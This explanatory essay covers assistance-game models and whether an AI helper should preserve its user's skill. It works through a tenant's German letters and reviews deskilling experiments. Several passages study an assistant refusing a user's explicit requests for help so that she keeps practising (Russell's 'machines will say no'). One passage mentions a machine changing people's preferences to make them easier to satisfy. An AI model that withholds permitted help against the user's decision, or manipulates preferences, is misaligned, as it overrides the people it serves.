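# How assistance models account for the effect of AI help on human skill

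## What is an assistance game, and what does it assume about the human?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a helper that has to infer the goals of the person it works for. It has two players, a human and an assistant (a robot or a piece of software), who share one reward that only the human knows. Researchers in AI and robotics use these games to design assistants and to prove results about how an ideal one would behave. The researchers who built the standard versions were studying the assistant's ignorance of what the person wants, and they held the person's ability fixed. So the standard versions don't model how people who get a lot of help with a task may lose their skill at it, or never acquire it, though an assistance game seems like a natural way to work out what a good helper should do about that.

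To illustrate the definitions, suppose a tenant's heating has broken and she has to write to her landlord in German, which she doesn't speak well. Her word processor has a writing assistant.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later papers still use with small changes. The game consists of:

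- A set of states $S$. A state $s$ holds everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Here it is the draft as it stands.
- Two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant. She types and deletes; the assistant edits, suggests or does nothing.
- A transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted.
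- Reward parameters $\theta$, which encode what the human wants. She sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not. The tenant may want a firm letter or a friendly one.
- A reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the score that both players receive at each step.
- A starting distribution $P_0$ over states and reward parameters. Both players know it.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now.

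Both players try to make the same number as large as possible, the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The symbols $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ stand for policies. A policy gives the probability of each action for anything a player might have observed. A best response is the policy that scores highest when the other player's policy is fixed. The game is partially observable because the assistant sees the draft and the tenant's edits but never sees $\theta$.

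The assistant shares the person's reward without taking on the person's tastes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn to get that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

### From hidden goals to a cooperative game

The idea of an assistance game is older than the term. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described a "hidden-goal" problem in which a user pursues one of a finite set of goals and an assistant watches and helps. The paper modelled the user as a policy that maps the current state and goal to a distribution over actions, and it did not require this policy to be good.

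In one test, 12 graduate students fetched objects in a grid of 49 rooms while the assistant tried to open the right door ahead of them. The assistant cut the number of actions by more than half. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The study measured the users' effort and did not test whether they became better or worse at finding their way.

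Fern and colleagues treat the user as a part of the environment that the assistant predicts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the human a player who also chooses a policy with the shared reward in view, and this changes what she should do. In their example, the human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$.

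Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that she likes staples very slightly more. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if she made two staples, the robot would infer that she wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. So she makes one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. The two choices are equally good when $92(1-\theta) = 51$, which gives $\theta = 41/92$. By symmetry, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only at $\theta = 1/2$.

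Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this teaching, which can mislead readers interested in human skill, because here the human teaches the assistant $\theta$. Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses the idea in the same way. It studies "pedagogic" humans, who choose actions partly for what those actions convey, and "pragmatic" robots, which interpret them that way. In the paper's block-building task, the human wants one of two shapes. If the robot interprets each block as if she were working alone, and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will build the wrong shape whatever she does. If it expects her to be communicating, a single block can be enough to show which shape she wants. This gives her more control over the result, but her skill at building plays no part in it.

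### Why one planner is enough

Planning for two partners who each know things the other doesn't is very hard in general. Assistance games avoid the worst of this because they reduce to a problem with a single decision-maker. The reduction is easiest to follow with the human's policy held fixed:

1. Suppose for a moment that the assistant knows both $\theta$ and $\pi_H$. From its side, the tenant is then just part of how the world works. It makes an edit, she types something with known probabilities, and the draft changes. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, a planning problem in which one decision-maker sees the state, acts, and lands in a new state with known probabilities.
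2. Now hide $\theta$. There is one such process for each possible $\theta$, and the assistant is in one of them without knowing which. Equivalently, there is a single process whose state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The assistant sees the first half. The second half stays hidden and never changes during the episode.
3. The tenant's actions are evidence about the hidden half. If the assistant holds a belief $b(\theta)$ and sees her take action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives a new belief proportional to $b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$.
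4. The assistant plans over the visible state and its belief. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward, and this includes the value of anything the action might reveal. Asking "firm or friendly?" adds nothing to the letter and may still be the best move.

Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Solving it gives the assistant's best response to that human policy.

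Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a stronger version that doesn't fix the human's policy beforehand. They imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see and gives each of them a rule before every move. The human's rule lists an action for each possible $\theta$. Since $\theta$ is the only private information in the game, the coordinator needs to track only the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on those two things. This makes the problem exponentially easier than the general two-partner one, but it is still hard. Fern and colleagues showed that even hidden-goal problems with no randomness in the environment are PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for problems in that class.

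The person's ability can be represented in $A^H$, the moves open to her (two items against the robot's 90), or in $T$, which determines what her moves accomplish, but it is mostly represented in $\pi_H$, which describes how well she chooses. A common version of $\pi_H$ makes an action's probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta))$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action and $\beta$ is a number that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a "rationality" parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and at very high $\beta$ she almost never makes a mistake. The standard model keeps $\beta$ constant, though it is about the closest thing the model has to a skill variable.

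Some versions let the assistant update its model of the user. In Fern and colleagues' version, the assistant re-estimates the user's policy after every episode, so its estimates would eventually reflect any improvement in the user. But it would treat the change as a correction to its earlier estimate. When it plans, it assumes that the user's policy will stay the same whatever help it gives.

### AssistanceZero and the person it models

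For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger one, in which the goal is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible house plans. A human builds the house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

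Even after careful tuning, an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method built at most about 7% of the house. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the human's next actions, and a search procedure borrowed from AlphaZero, the Go- and chess-playing program, uses those predictions to choose what to do. With a simulated human, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179, while the share of the house completed rose from 90.0% to 92.6%. Assistants that Laidlaw and colleagues trained by imitation, roughly as companies train autocomplete tools, saved the human four or five actions.

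Sixteen real people then built houses alone and with each of three helpers: AssistanceZero, an imitation-trained assistant and a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. These results are good evidence that assistance games can produce useful help outside toy problems, though the sample is small and the task is narrow.

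This work models the human as a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, so her next action depends only on the current state $s$ and on what she wants, $\theta$. If two people face the same half-built house with the same plan, the model gives them the same chance of placing the next block correctly, even if one has built fifty houses and the other has only watched an assistant build fifty. Practice and disuse can affect her modeled actions only if the state includes her skill.

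The software models people in slightly more detail than the formula does. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a network with a memory of earlier moves predicted people better than one without, and they suggest that such a network can detect differences in skill between players. That helps an assistant infer what sort of builder it is working with. But the network doesn't model how help changes the builder, and the training data, 18 building sessions by five people, could hardly have supported a model that did.

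The user study similarly treats human learning as a nuisance to cancel out. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues expected people to speed up with repetition, so they balanced the order of the conditions to keep this from biasing the comparison. That is the correct design for measuring how much an assistant helps.

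The definition of the game doesn't require this choice. A modeller can replace the state $s$ with a pair $(s, k)$, where $k$ is the person's skill, and add a rule for how $k$ rises when she does the work and falls when she doesn't. If the assistant can't see $k$, it has to infer $k$ as well as $\theta$, and $k$, unlike $\theta$, changes over time, partly because of what the assistant does. Most authors have had no reason to include skill. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) includes a human who learns, but she learns what she likes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) defines a human policy as a map from private preferences to actions, with no variable for ability.

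### Wants, skill and joint performance

The example of the tenant's letter involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is what the tenant wants, $\theta$, which might be a letter that gets the heating fixed and keeps the landlord friendly. The second is her skill, $k$, a number from 0 to 1. We can observe it through her unaided performance, the quality of the letter she would write without the assistant. The third is the assisted performance of the tenant and assistant together, the quality of the letter she actually sends.

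An assistant that confuses what a person wants with how skilled she is can infer the wrong goal. Suppose someone learning German writes "ich will" ("I want") in a letter, which is blunter than the polite "ich möchte" ("I would like"). The assistant starts with a 50% probability that she wants the letter to be firm and 50% that she wants it to be friendly. If it assumes she is a fluent writer, who would use the blunt form 60% of the time in a firm letter and 10% of the time in a friendly one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "firm" to 86%. But a learner may write "ich will" 40% of the time in a friendly letter because it is the phrase she knows. The probability then rises only to 60%, and it may make sense to ask her which she wants. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) models the two separately, with one set of hidden parameters for what the person wants and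 another for the biases in how she pursues it. These biases can make the assistant's advice more or less useful, but the model treats them as fixed.

Inferring skill from joint performance causes a different error, because a good assistant can hide differences in skill. Suppose the tenant would score 0.3 alone and her neighbour, who grew up in Hamburg, would score 0.8. With a good assistant, both may send letters that score 0.9. If the tenant lets the assistant write for a winter and her own German slips to 0.2, her letters can still score 0.9. In that case the shared reward, which in this game is the quality of the letter, does not change.

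## Why does the standard helper have no reason to preserve human skill?

If the tenant's letters score 0.9 whether or not her German slips, an assistant that maximises the quality of the letters gains nothing by keeping her German up. This result rests on three assumptions:

- The person's skill stays the same whatever the assistant does.
- The assistant is there in every round.
- Only task outcomes earn reward. Being able to write a good letter counts for nothing until she writes one.

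Correcting the first assumption isn't enough to make the assistant preserve skill. The assumption is false, and a modeller can fix it by adding skill to the state, but an assistant that predicts the loss of skill perfectly may still score highest on its objective by causing that loss.

### An assistant that foresees the loss

Suppose the tenant has to write to her landlord every month. The numbers here are invented. In each round, the assistant either writes the letter, for an expected payoff of 0.95, or leaves it to her, for an expected payoff of 0.8 if she is skilled and 0.4 if she isn't. She starts out skilled and permanently loses the skill after one round without practice. Real skills fade more slowly, but this simplification leaves only two plans worth comparing. The discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff of $x$ in every round is worth $x/(1-0.95) = 20x$ in total.

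If the assistant never leaves, always writing the letter is worth $0.95 \times 20 = 19$, and always letting her practise is worth $0.8 \times 20 = 16$. Letting her practise for a while and taking over later gives a total between the two. So the best plan is to write the first letter, even though the assistant's model predicts that her skill will then be gone.

The calculation doesn't include the 0.4 because skill affects the total only in rounds where the person does the task, and an assistant that always takes over leaves no such rounds. By the same argument, under any rule of learning and forgetting, no plan beats taking over every time as long as the assistant does at least as well as the person could at any skill level she might reach.

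The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. If her skilled score were 0.97, practice would be worth 19.4, and the assistant should leave the letters to her. The conclusion also depends on the assistant replacing her instead of working with her. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a worker whose output depends on her effort, her skill and the AI's help together. Her skill rises at a rate that depends on her effort and falls at a constant rate. With skill held fixed, productivity rises with assistance. Once skill can change, more assistance can lower long-run productivity, even with a fully reliable AI, when the loss from deskilling outweighs the direct gain. Relaxing the first assumption can therefore be enough to give the assistant a reason to preserve a person's skill when that person stays part of the production, but not when the assistant can do the whole job better.

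### When the assistant can leave

We now relax the second assumption as well. At the end of each round, the assistant becomes permanently unavailable with probability $q$, after which the tenant writes her own letters with whatever skill she has left.

Practice is still worth 16, because she scores 0.8 with or without the assistant. Call the value of always taking over $A$. It satisfies

$$A = 0.95 + 0.95\,[(1-q)A + 8q]$$

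The first term is this month's letter. In the brackets, the assistant stays with probability $1-q$ and the situation repeats. With probability $q$ she is on her own and unskilled, which is worth $0.4 \times 20 = 8$. Solving for $A$ gives

$$A = \frac{0.95 + 7.6q}{0.05 + 0.95q}$$

The two plans are equally good when $A = 16$, which simplifies to $0.15 = 7.6q$. Written out with the original numbers, the threshold is

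$$q^* = \frac{(0.95-0.8)(1-0.95)}{0.95 \times (0.8-0.4)} \approx 0.0197$$

Preserving her skill is worth more than taking over when the withdrawal chance $q$ is above about 2% per round. At 2%, the assistant lasts about 51 rounds on average, or a little over four years of monthly letters. Taking over is worth 17.2 at $q = 1\%$ and 13.6 at $q = 5\%$.

In the equation $0.15 = 7.6q$, 0.15 is what the assistant gains now by writing the letter itself. If the assistant then disappears, she loses 0.4 in every later round, a loss with a present value of 7.6.

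Two per cent is low enough to suggest that almost any realistic assistant should protect the skill. But the threshold moves a lot with the assumptions, and the assumption that she can never recover is the least realistic one. Suppose that once she works alone, each round restores her skill with probability $r$. The loss she suffers when the assistant leaves then shrinks from 8 to $0.4/(1 - 0.95(1-r))$, and the threshold becomes

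$$q^*(r) = \frac{0.15\,[1 - 0.95(1-r)]}{0.95 \times 0.4}$$

| Change to the example | Threshold for $q$ |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Discount factor 0.99 (more patient) | 0.4% |
| Discount factor 0.90 (less patient) | 4.2% |
| Skilled person scores 0.6 instead of 0.8 | 9.2% |
| 10% chance per round of relearning alone | 5.7% |
| 50% chance per round of relearning alone | 20.7% |

Someone who can pick the skill up again in a couple of rounds has little reason to keep practising for the sake of insurance.

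Temporary failures also give much less reason to practice than permanent withdrawal does. If the assistant sometimes fails for a single round, an unskilled person loses 0.4 in that round only. In the original example, the assistant would have to fail in more than a quarter of all rounds for practice to be worthwhile.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, analyse a firm that faces much the same choice over two periods. The firm sets an engagement level $h$ between 0 and 1, which is how much of the workflow goes through the worker. The AI produces output $\alpha$ when it works. It fails with probability $f$, and then the worker does the job at her own skill $k$. Expected output is proportional to

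$$(1-f)\,[\alpha + \delta h(k-\alpha)] + f k$$

where $\delta$ measures how far her involvement changes the result while the AI is working. If $k$ is below $\alpha$, involving her lowers output today. But it also changes her skill in the next period:

$$k' = k + (1-f)\,[h(\phi f + \eta) - \eta]\,(\alpha - k)$$

Here $\phi$ is a rate of learning and $\eta$ a rate of erosion. In the last period skill has no later use, so the firm leaves everything to the AI for every worker below $\alpha$. In the first period the firm aims for a target level of skill, which rises with the chance that the AI will fail later but doesn't depend on how good the AI will be when it works. In the tenant's example the assistant's quality does matter, because keeping her skilled means withholding help in every later round too.

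The two models also differ on whose skill to protect. In the tenant's example, preserving skill requires less sacrifice when the person is nearly as good as the assistant. Singh and colleagues find that the firm engages its weakest workers most. They assume that learning is proportional to the gap between the worker and the AI, and that wages rise ever faster with skill, so the weakest workers give the firm the most fallback per dollar. Having to pay skilled workers more also gives the firm a reason to hold skill down. An assistance game has no such reason, so only the fallback part of the model applies to it.

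The engagement needed to keep skill steady is $\eta/(\phi f + \eta)$, where $f$ is the AI's failure rate. With the rates from the paper's numerical illustration ($\phi = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.3$), it is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. A more reliable AI makes the skill less useful while also increasing the engagement needed to maintain it. Singh and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

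### Which reasons for keeping a skill survive?

A person has at least four reasons to stay skilled: she may lose the assistant, she has to judge its work, it learns what she wants from her choices, and she may value being able to do the task herself. If the assistant is better than she is and will always be available, the first reason no longer applies, but the other three still could.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by how hard it is to verify the result. A program can check a formal proof, so people can delegate proofs without trusting whoever writes them. Open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or intensive oversight. The letter is closer to research, since a tenant who doesn't know German can't tell that a sentence is rude.

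If the assistant's letters are better than the tenant's every time, she can't improve any of them by rewriting it. If they are better only on average, her judgement can still help. Suppose 95% of the assistant's letters are perfect and 5% are worthless, which gives an average of 0.95. A skilled tenant who spots every worthless letter and rewrites it at her usual 0.8 raises the average to 0.99. Under the harsh rule she can't achieve this, because she can't stay skilled while the assistant writes. But if practising in one round out of ten were enough to keep her skilled, she could write the letter herself in that round and check the assistant's letters in the other nine. Her average would be about 0.97, still higher than if she left everything to the assistant.

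In the game, the modeller stipulates that the assistant is better, but a real user first has to find out whether it is. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. Still, the user could have someone else check the assistant for her, such as her neighbour from Hamburg.

Her choices help the assistant infer $\theta$, and they help more when she is skilled. Seeing "ich will" made the assistant 86% sure that a fluent writer wanted a firm letter, but only 60% sure with a learner. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) builds in the same relationship by letting the rationality parameter $\beta$ rise with skill in simulated learners who fly racing drones.

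This reason weakens as the assistant learns. Because $\theta$ is fixed, the assistant can learn nothing more from her choices once it knows $\theta$. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game, the human's actions have no effect after the first round. If what she wants keeps changing, the assistant needs to keep hearing from her. But she only has to be able to express what she wants, which can be much easier than doing the task. For example, she can say "keep it friendly" in English. Expressing a want is hard to separate from doing the task only when people find out what they want by doing the work, as many do when they write.

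When human skill is itself the goal, it keeps its full value however reliable the helper is. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) gives performance driving, surgical training and rehabilitation as examples. A patient learning to walk again does not want a machine that walks for her. Skill can also be worth money outside the task. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers who can move between firms prefer the employer that builds their skill, because it raises their later wages. The firm then has a reason to keep them engaged even in the last period, when the fallback is worth nothing to it, but only as long as somebody pays for the skill.

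The worked example shows how much the tenant must value her skill for practice to be the better choice. If $q = 0$ and she receives a reward $v$ for every round that she ends with her skill intact, practice is worth $(0.8 + v) \times 20$, which exceeds 19 only if $v$ is greater than 0.15. Each month, being able to write German would have to be worth nearly a fifth as much to her as the letter itself. Some people value the skill that much, but others don't want it at all.

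### Russell's reply

A defender of assistance games can fairly answer that none of this counts against the formalism, because a modeller can include both skill in the state and a preference for competence in $\theta$. So if an assistant lets someone lose a skill she wanted to keep, the modeller left out something she cares about.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 definition, thinks people do care about their own autonomy and competence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that well-designed machines could recognise these as important parts of how people prefer to live, and could insist that people keep responsibility for their own well-being. "In other words," he writes, "machines will say no." In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation, he compared such a machine to a parent who at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces.

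But Russell doesn't claim that this solves what he calls enfeeblement, where people gradually hand their knowledge and skills to machines until they can't manage without the machines. The machines may advise against it, and people may overrule them. Russell estimates that humanity has spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because until now civilisation could continue only if each generation taught the next. Once machines can store the knowledge and also run things with it, the practical incentive to pass it on disappears. He describes this as a tragedy of the commons, because any one person may see no point in studying hard for years to learn skills that machines already have, but if everybody reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy. He concludes that the remedy has to be cultural rather than technical.

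The commons argument also exposes a gap in the formal reply. Suppose the tenant's German is worth 0.10 a round to her and 0.08 to other people, perhaps because she helps her neighbours with their letters. The total of 0.18 is more than the 0.15 lost to practice. An assistant that serves only her reward counts just the 0.10 and takes over, unless she cares about the neighbours' share. A taste for competence in each person's $\theta$ therefore doesn't guarantee that a society whose members are each well served will keep the skills it would want to keep. Russell envisions machines that learn the preferences of many people, and such a machine could count the full 0.18, which the two-player game alone can't do.

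Wang and colleagues argue that coaching cannot be an assistance game because, in their model, the two players don't share a reward. The learner wants to perform well now and is willing to rely on the coach to do so, while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would perform alone.

The helper's lack of a reason to preserve skill follows from what Wang and colleagues put into the learner's reward, and a modeller could choose a different reward. If the learner wants to become a good pilot, competence belongs in the reward parameters $\theta$, and her readiness to lean on the coach belongs in her policy $\pi_H$, as short-sightedness about her own goal. Both players can then share one reward. Wang and colleagues in any case train their coach by treating the learner's behaviour as part of the environment, which turns their game into a single-agent POMDP, much like an assistance game with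 a fixed human policy. Their objection is strong for learners who really want only today's lap time, but then they need to explain why the coach should pursue something else.

### Can the assistant infer a taste for competence?

Including the taste in $\theta$ helps only if the assistant can learn about it. In Russell's proposal, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, but behaviour is poor evidence of this taste.

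The assistant can learn little from past behaviour because people needed the skills before it arrived. The tenant would have learned some German whether she enjoyed being able to write it or just wanted her heating fixed. In the interview, Russell suggests that societies reward learning with grades, praise and prizes mostly because competence has been useful. He expects that these rewards may decay quickly once competence is no longer useful. If he is right, even a very long record of people working hard to become skilled doesn't show that they would want the skill for its own sake.

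Once the assistant is there, it can watch whether she asks for help. What a request means depends on the model of the person. Suppose the assistant will never leave, and it starts with even odds that she values her skill at 0.4 a round or at nothing. If $P$ is the probability that she has the taste, practice is worth $16 + 8P$ and taking over is worth 19, so it should refuse to write the letter while $P$ is above 37.5%. Now she asks it to write one. Consider two models of her:

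- She weighs the long-run effects of help. With the taste she would ask 10% of the time, and without it 90%. A single request lowers $P$ to 10%, and the assistant takes over.
- She is busy and short-sighted. With the taste she would ask 80% of the time, and without it 90%. A single request lowers $P$ only to 47%, and the assistant should still say no. It would take five requests to change the answer.

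The assistant can't tell from requests alone which model is right, because a sensible person who doesn't care about the skill and a short-sighted person who does can behave almost identically.

The second model is probably closer to the truth for many users. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term drawbacks. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who use a language model to learn have to judge for themselves whether its help leaves them enough practice, and they may increasingly leave that judgment to the system too. A request for help then reflects the person's guess about how much practice they need as much as what they want. An assistant that treats every request as a considered choice will systematically underestimate how much people want to keep their skills.

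The assistant can also ask the tenant what she prefers. In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats choices between vaguely described options as only indirect evidence of preferences. He defines preferences over whole future lives, as if a person could watch a film of each and pick one. An assistant could offer a rough version of this choice by asking whether, in a year, she would rather have slightly better letters that she couldn't write herself or slightly worse ones that she could. In the example with even odds, the best plan without her answer is practice, which is worth 20 on average. With a truthful answer, the assistant gets 24 if she has the taste and 19 if she doesn't, which averages 21.5. The gain of 1.5 is ten times what the assistant earns by writing one letter in her place.

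The answer might not be truthful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell grants that people cannot necessarily articulate their values and needs, and gives this as a reason to build machines that learn from more than instructions. It is also easier for people to dismiss being unable to write without help when they are asked about it than when they are in a meeting with the landlord.

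Finally, a person's taste for keeping a skill may change. Someone who stops writing German may stop minding that she can't. The standard game can't represent this because it holds $\theta$ fixed. A modeller who lets $\theta$ change runs into a problem with how to write the taste down. A taste worth 0.4 can be written as a bonus in each round that ends with the skill intact, or as a penalty in each round that ends without it. The two are equivalent when the taste is fixed, since practice beats taking over by 5 either way (24 to 19 with the bonus, 16 to 11 with the penalty).

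In another version of the example, the taste disappears along with the skill, and each round is scored by what she wants at the time. With the bonus, practice still wins by 24 to 19. With the penalty, taking over wins by 19 to 16, because she soon stops caring that the assistant does the task. Taking over wins even if she minds for nine rounds before she stops caring. Russell argues that, in general, an intelligent machine might set out to change human preferences because this makes them easier to satisfy.

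He considers it unclear whether the earlier or the later preferences should prevail in such cases. He suggests that machines could learn which ways of changing people's preferences those people find acceptable. In the tenant's case, the assistant would have to learn this before it writes the first letter, because afterwards she may have lost both the skill and the wish to regain it.

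## What does AI help do to the skill people have without it?

The 2% threshold in the tenant's example depended on an invented rate of forgetting. Realistic numbers have to come from experiments, and most of the relevant ones use the same design. One group does a task with an AI assistant and another does it alone, then both take the same test without the assistant.

If the group that had help scores lower, at least three things could have happened. Suppose the tenant gets her German case endings wrong when the assistant is off. She may have known them once and forgotten them, which is deskilling. She may never have learned them, because the assistant filled them in when she would otherwise have looked them up. Or she may know them but not bother to check them, because she has got used to instant letters. Her letter looks the same in all three cases, but a model of her skill $k$ should lower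 $k$ in the first, hold $k$ at its starting value in the second, and leave $k$ as it is in the third.

### Learning less

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested people on logic puzzles, partly to limit differences in what they already knew. Each puzzle had six objects and five clues that together fixed their order. The 124 participants, all US adults with a degree, solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, worked on puzzles for another 20 minutes, then solved puzzles alone again. In the middle phase, 42 participants had no help. The others could click a button to learn the correct place of one randomly chosen object. Each click cost 0.1 points for 43 people and 0.18 points for 39. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, so the two prices differed by little more than a cent per click.

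People offered cheap help asked for it 6.67 times on average, and those offered expensive help asked 3.33 times. Wu and colleagues measured skill as correctly placed objects per minute. From the first phase to the last, this rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence for these differences is weak, because both the effect of price on requests and the gap in skill gains between cheap help and no help are significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). One reason may be that 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

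All three groups improved, so the cheap-help group learned less rather than lost skill. By the end, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

Wu and colleagues then computed the share of time a person spent working on each puzzle before first asking for help. Using a statistical model that estimates ability from both accuracy and speed, they found that people who worked alone for longer gained more. One extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. The number of requests did not predict how much people gained once the model accounted for initial ability. On this account, someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks for three objects learns more than someone who asks for one immediately.

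The idea is plausible, but the experiment gives it only modest support. The estimate for independent work is 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. The estimate for requests is almost exactly zero, but its interval reaches 0.124, so the two could easily be equal. When Wu and colleagues predicted the scores of people whose data had not been used to fit the model, independent work was a slightly better predictor than requests. They also point out that the link is an association, because they randomised the price but each participant chose how long to think. A person who enjoys puzzles may think longer and improve faster for that reason alone.

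Predictions based on the middle phase overestimated how well people who had used help would later perform without it, and underestimated this for people who hadn't used help. This side result bears on the error, described earlier, of inferring skill from joint performance.

Programmers learning a new tool show a larger gap. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could consult a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution on request. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations). They weren't significantly faster on the tasks, because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.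 All 26 assisted programmers finished both tasks, while four of the 26 unaided programmers did not.

Since everyone started with no knowledge of Trio, the gap almost certainly reflects a failure to learn rather than forgetting. It was widest on questions about debugging, where one would expect the unaided group to have learned more, because they had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The unaided group scored higher at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior.

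Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assisted programmers by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
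| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The average over these 24 people is about 51%, which implies that the unaided group scored roughly two-thirds. So the seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people with no assistant. But they chose that approach themselves, and a programmer who asks why something works is probably a good learner anyway. The exact percentages are also unreliable for groups of two to seven people.

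The largest classroom experiment supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), originally titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, others also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third set had a version that gave hints and withheld answers.

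With the plain chatbot, practice scores were 48% higher than in the textbook classes, but exam scores were 17% lower. On the exam's scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.054 below the textbook classes' average of 0.321, or about 0.2 standard deviations. With the hint-giving version, practice scores were 127% higher and exam scores were about the same as without AI (a difference of −0.004).

The plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it each practice problem ten times. To test whether it had harmed pupils by teaching them mistakes, they compared problems it often got wrong with problems it rarely did. Its logical errors, by far the more common kind, sharply reduced its benefit during practice but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. Its arithmetic errors may have had a slight effect on the exam. They conclude that the harm came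 mainly from pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch", since the most common message to it was a request for the answer.

If they are right, better models won't remove the problem, and later experiments with more accurate assistants support their explanation. Pupils with the plain chatbot also didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam, so an assistant can't rely on asking people whether its help is teaching them anything.

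### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with US adults recruited online. Unlike the other studies, these measured skipped problems. Participants could skip a problem at any point. They received a flat fee and were not penalized for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision to stop trying.

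In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and then three more. One group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the right answers, for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%. The group that worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

These figures exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that filter by asking GPT-5. Together, the main filter and a simple attention check removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it, which left the unaided group with its stronger members.

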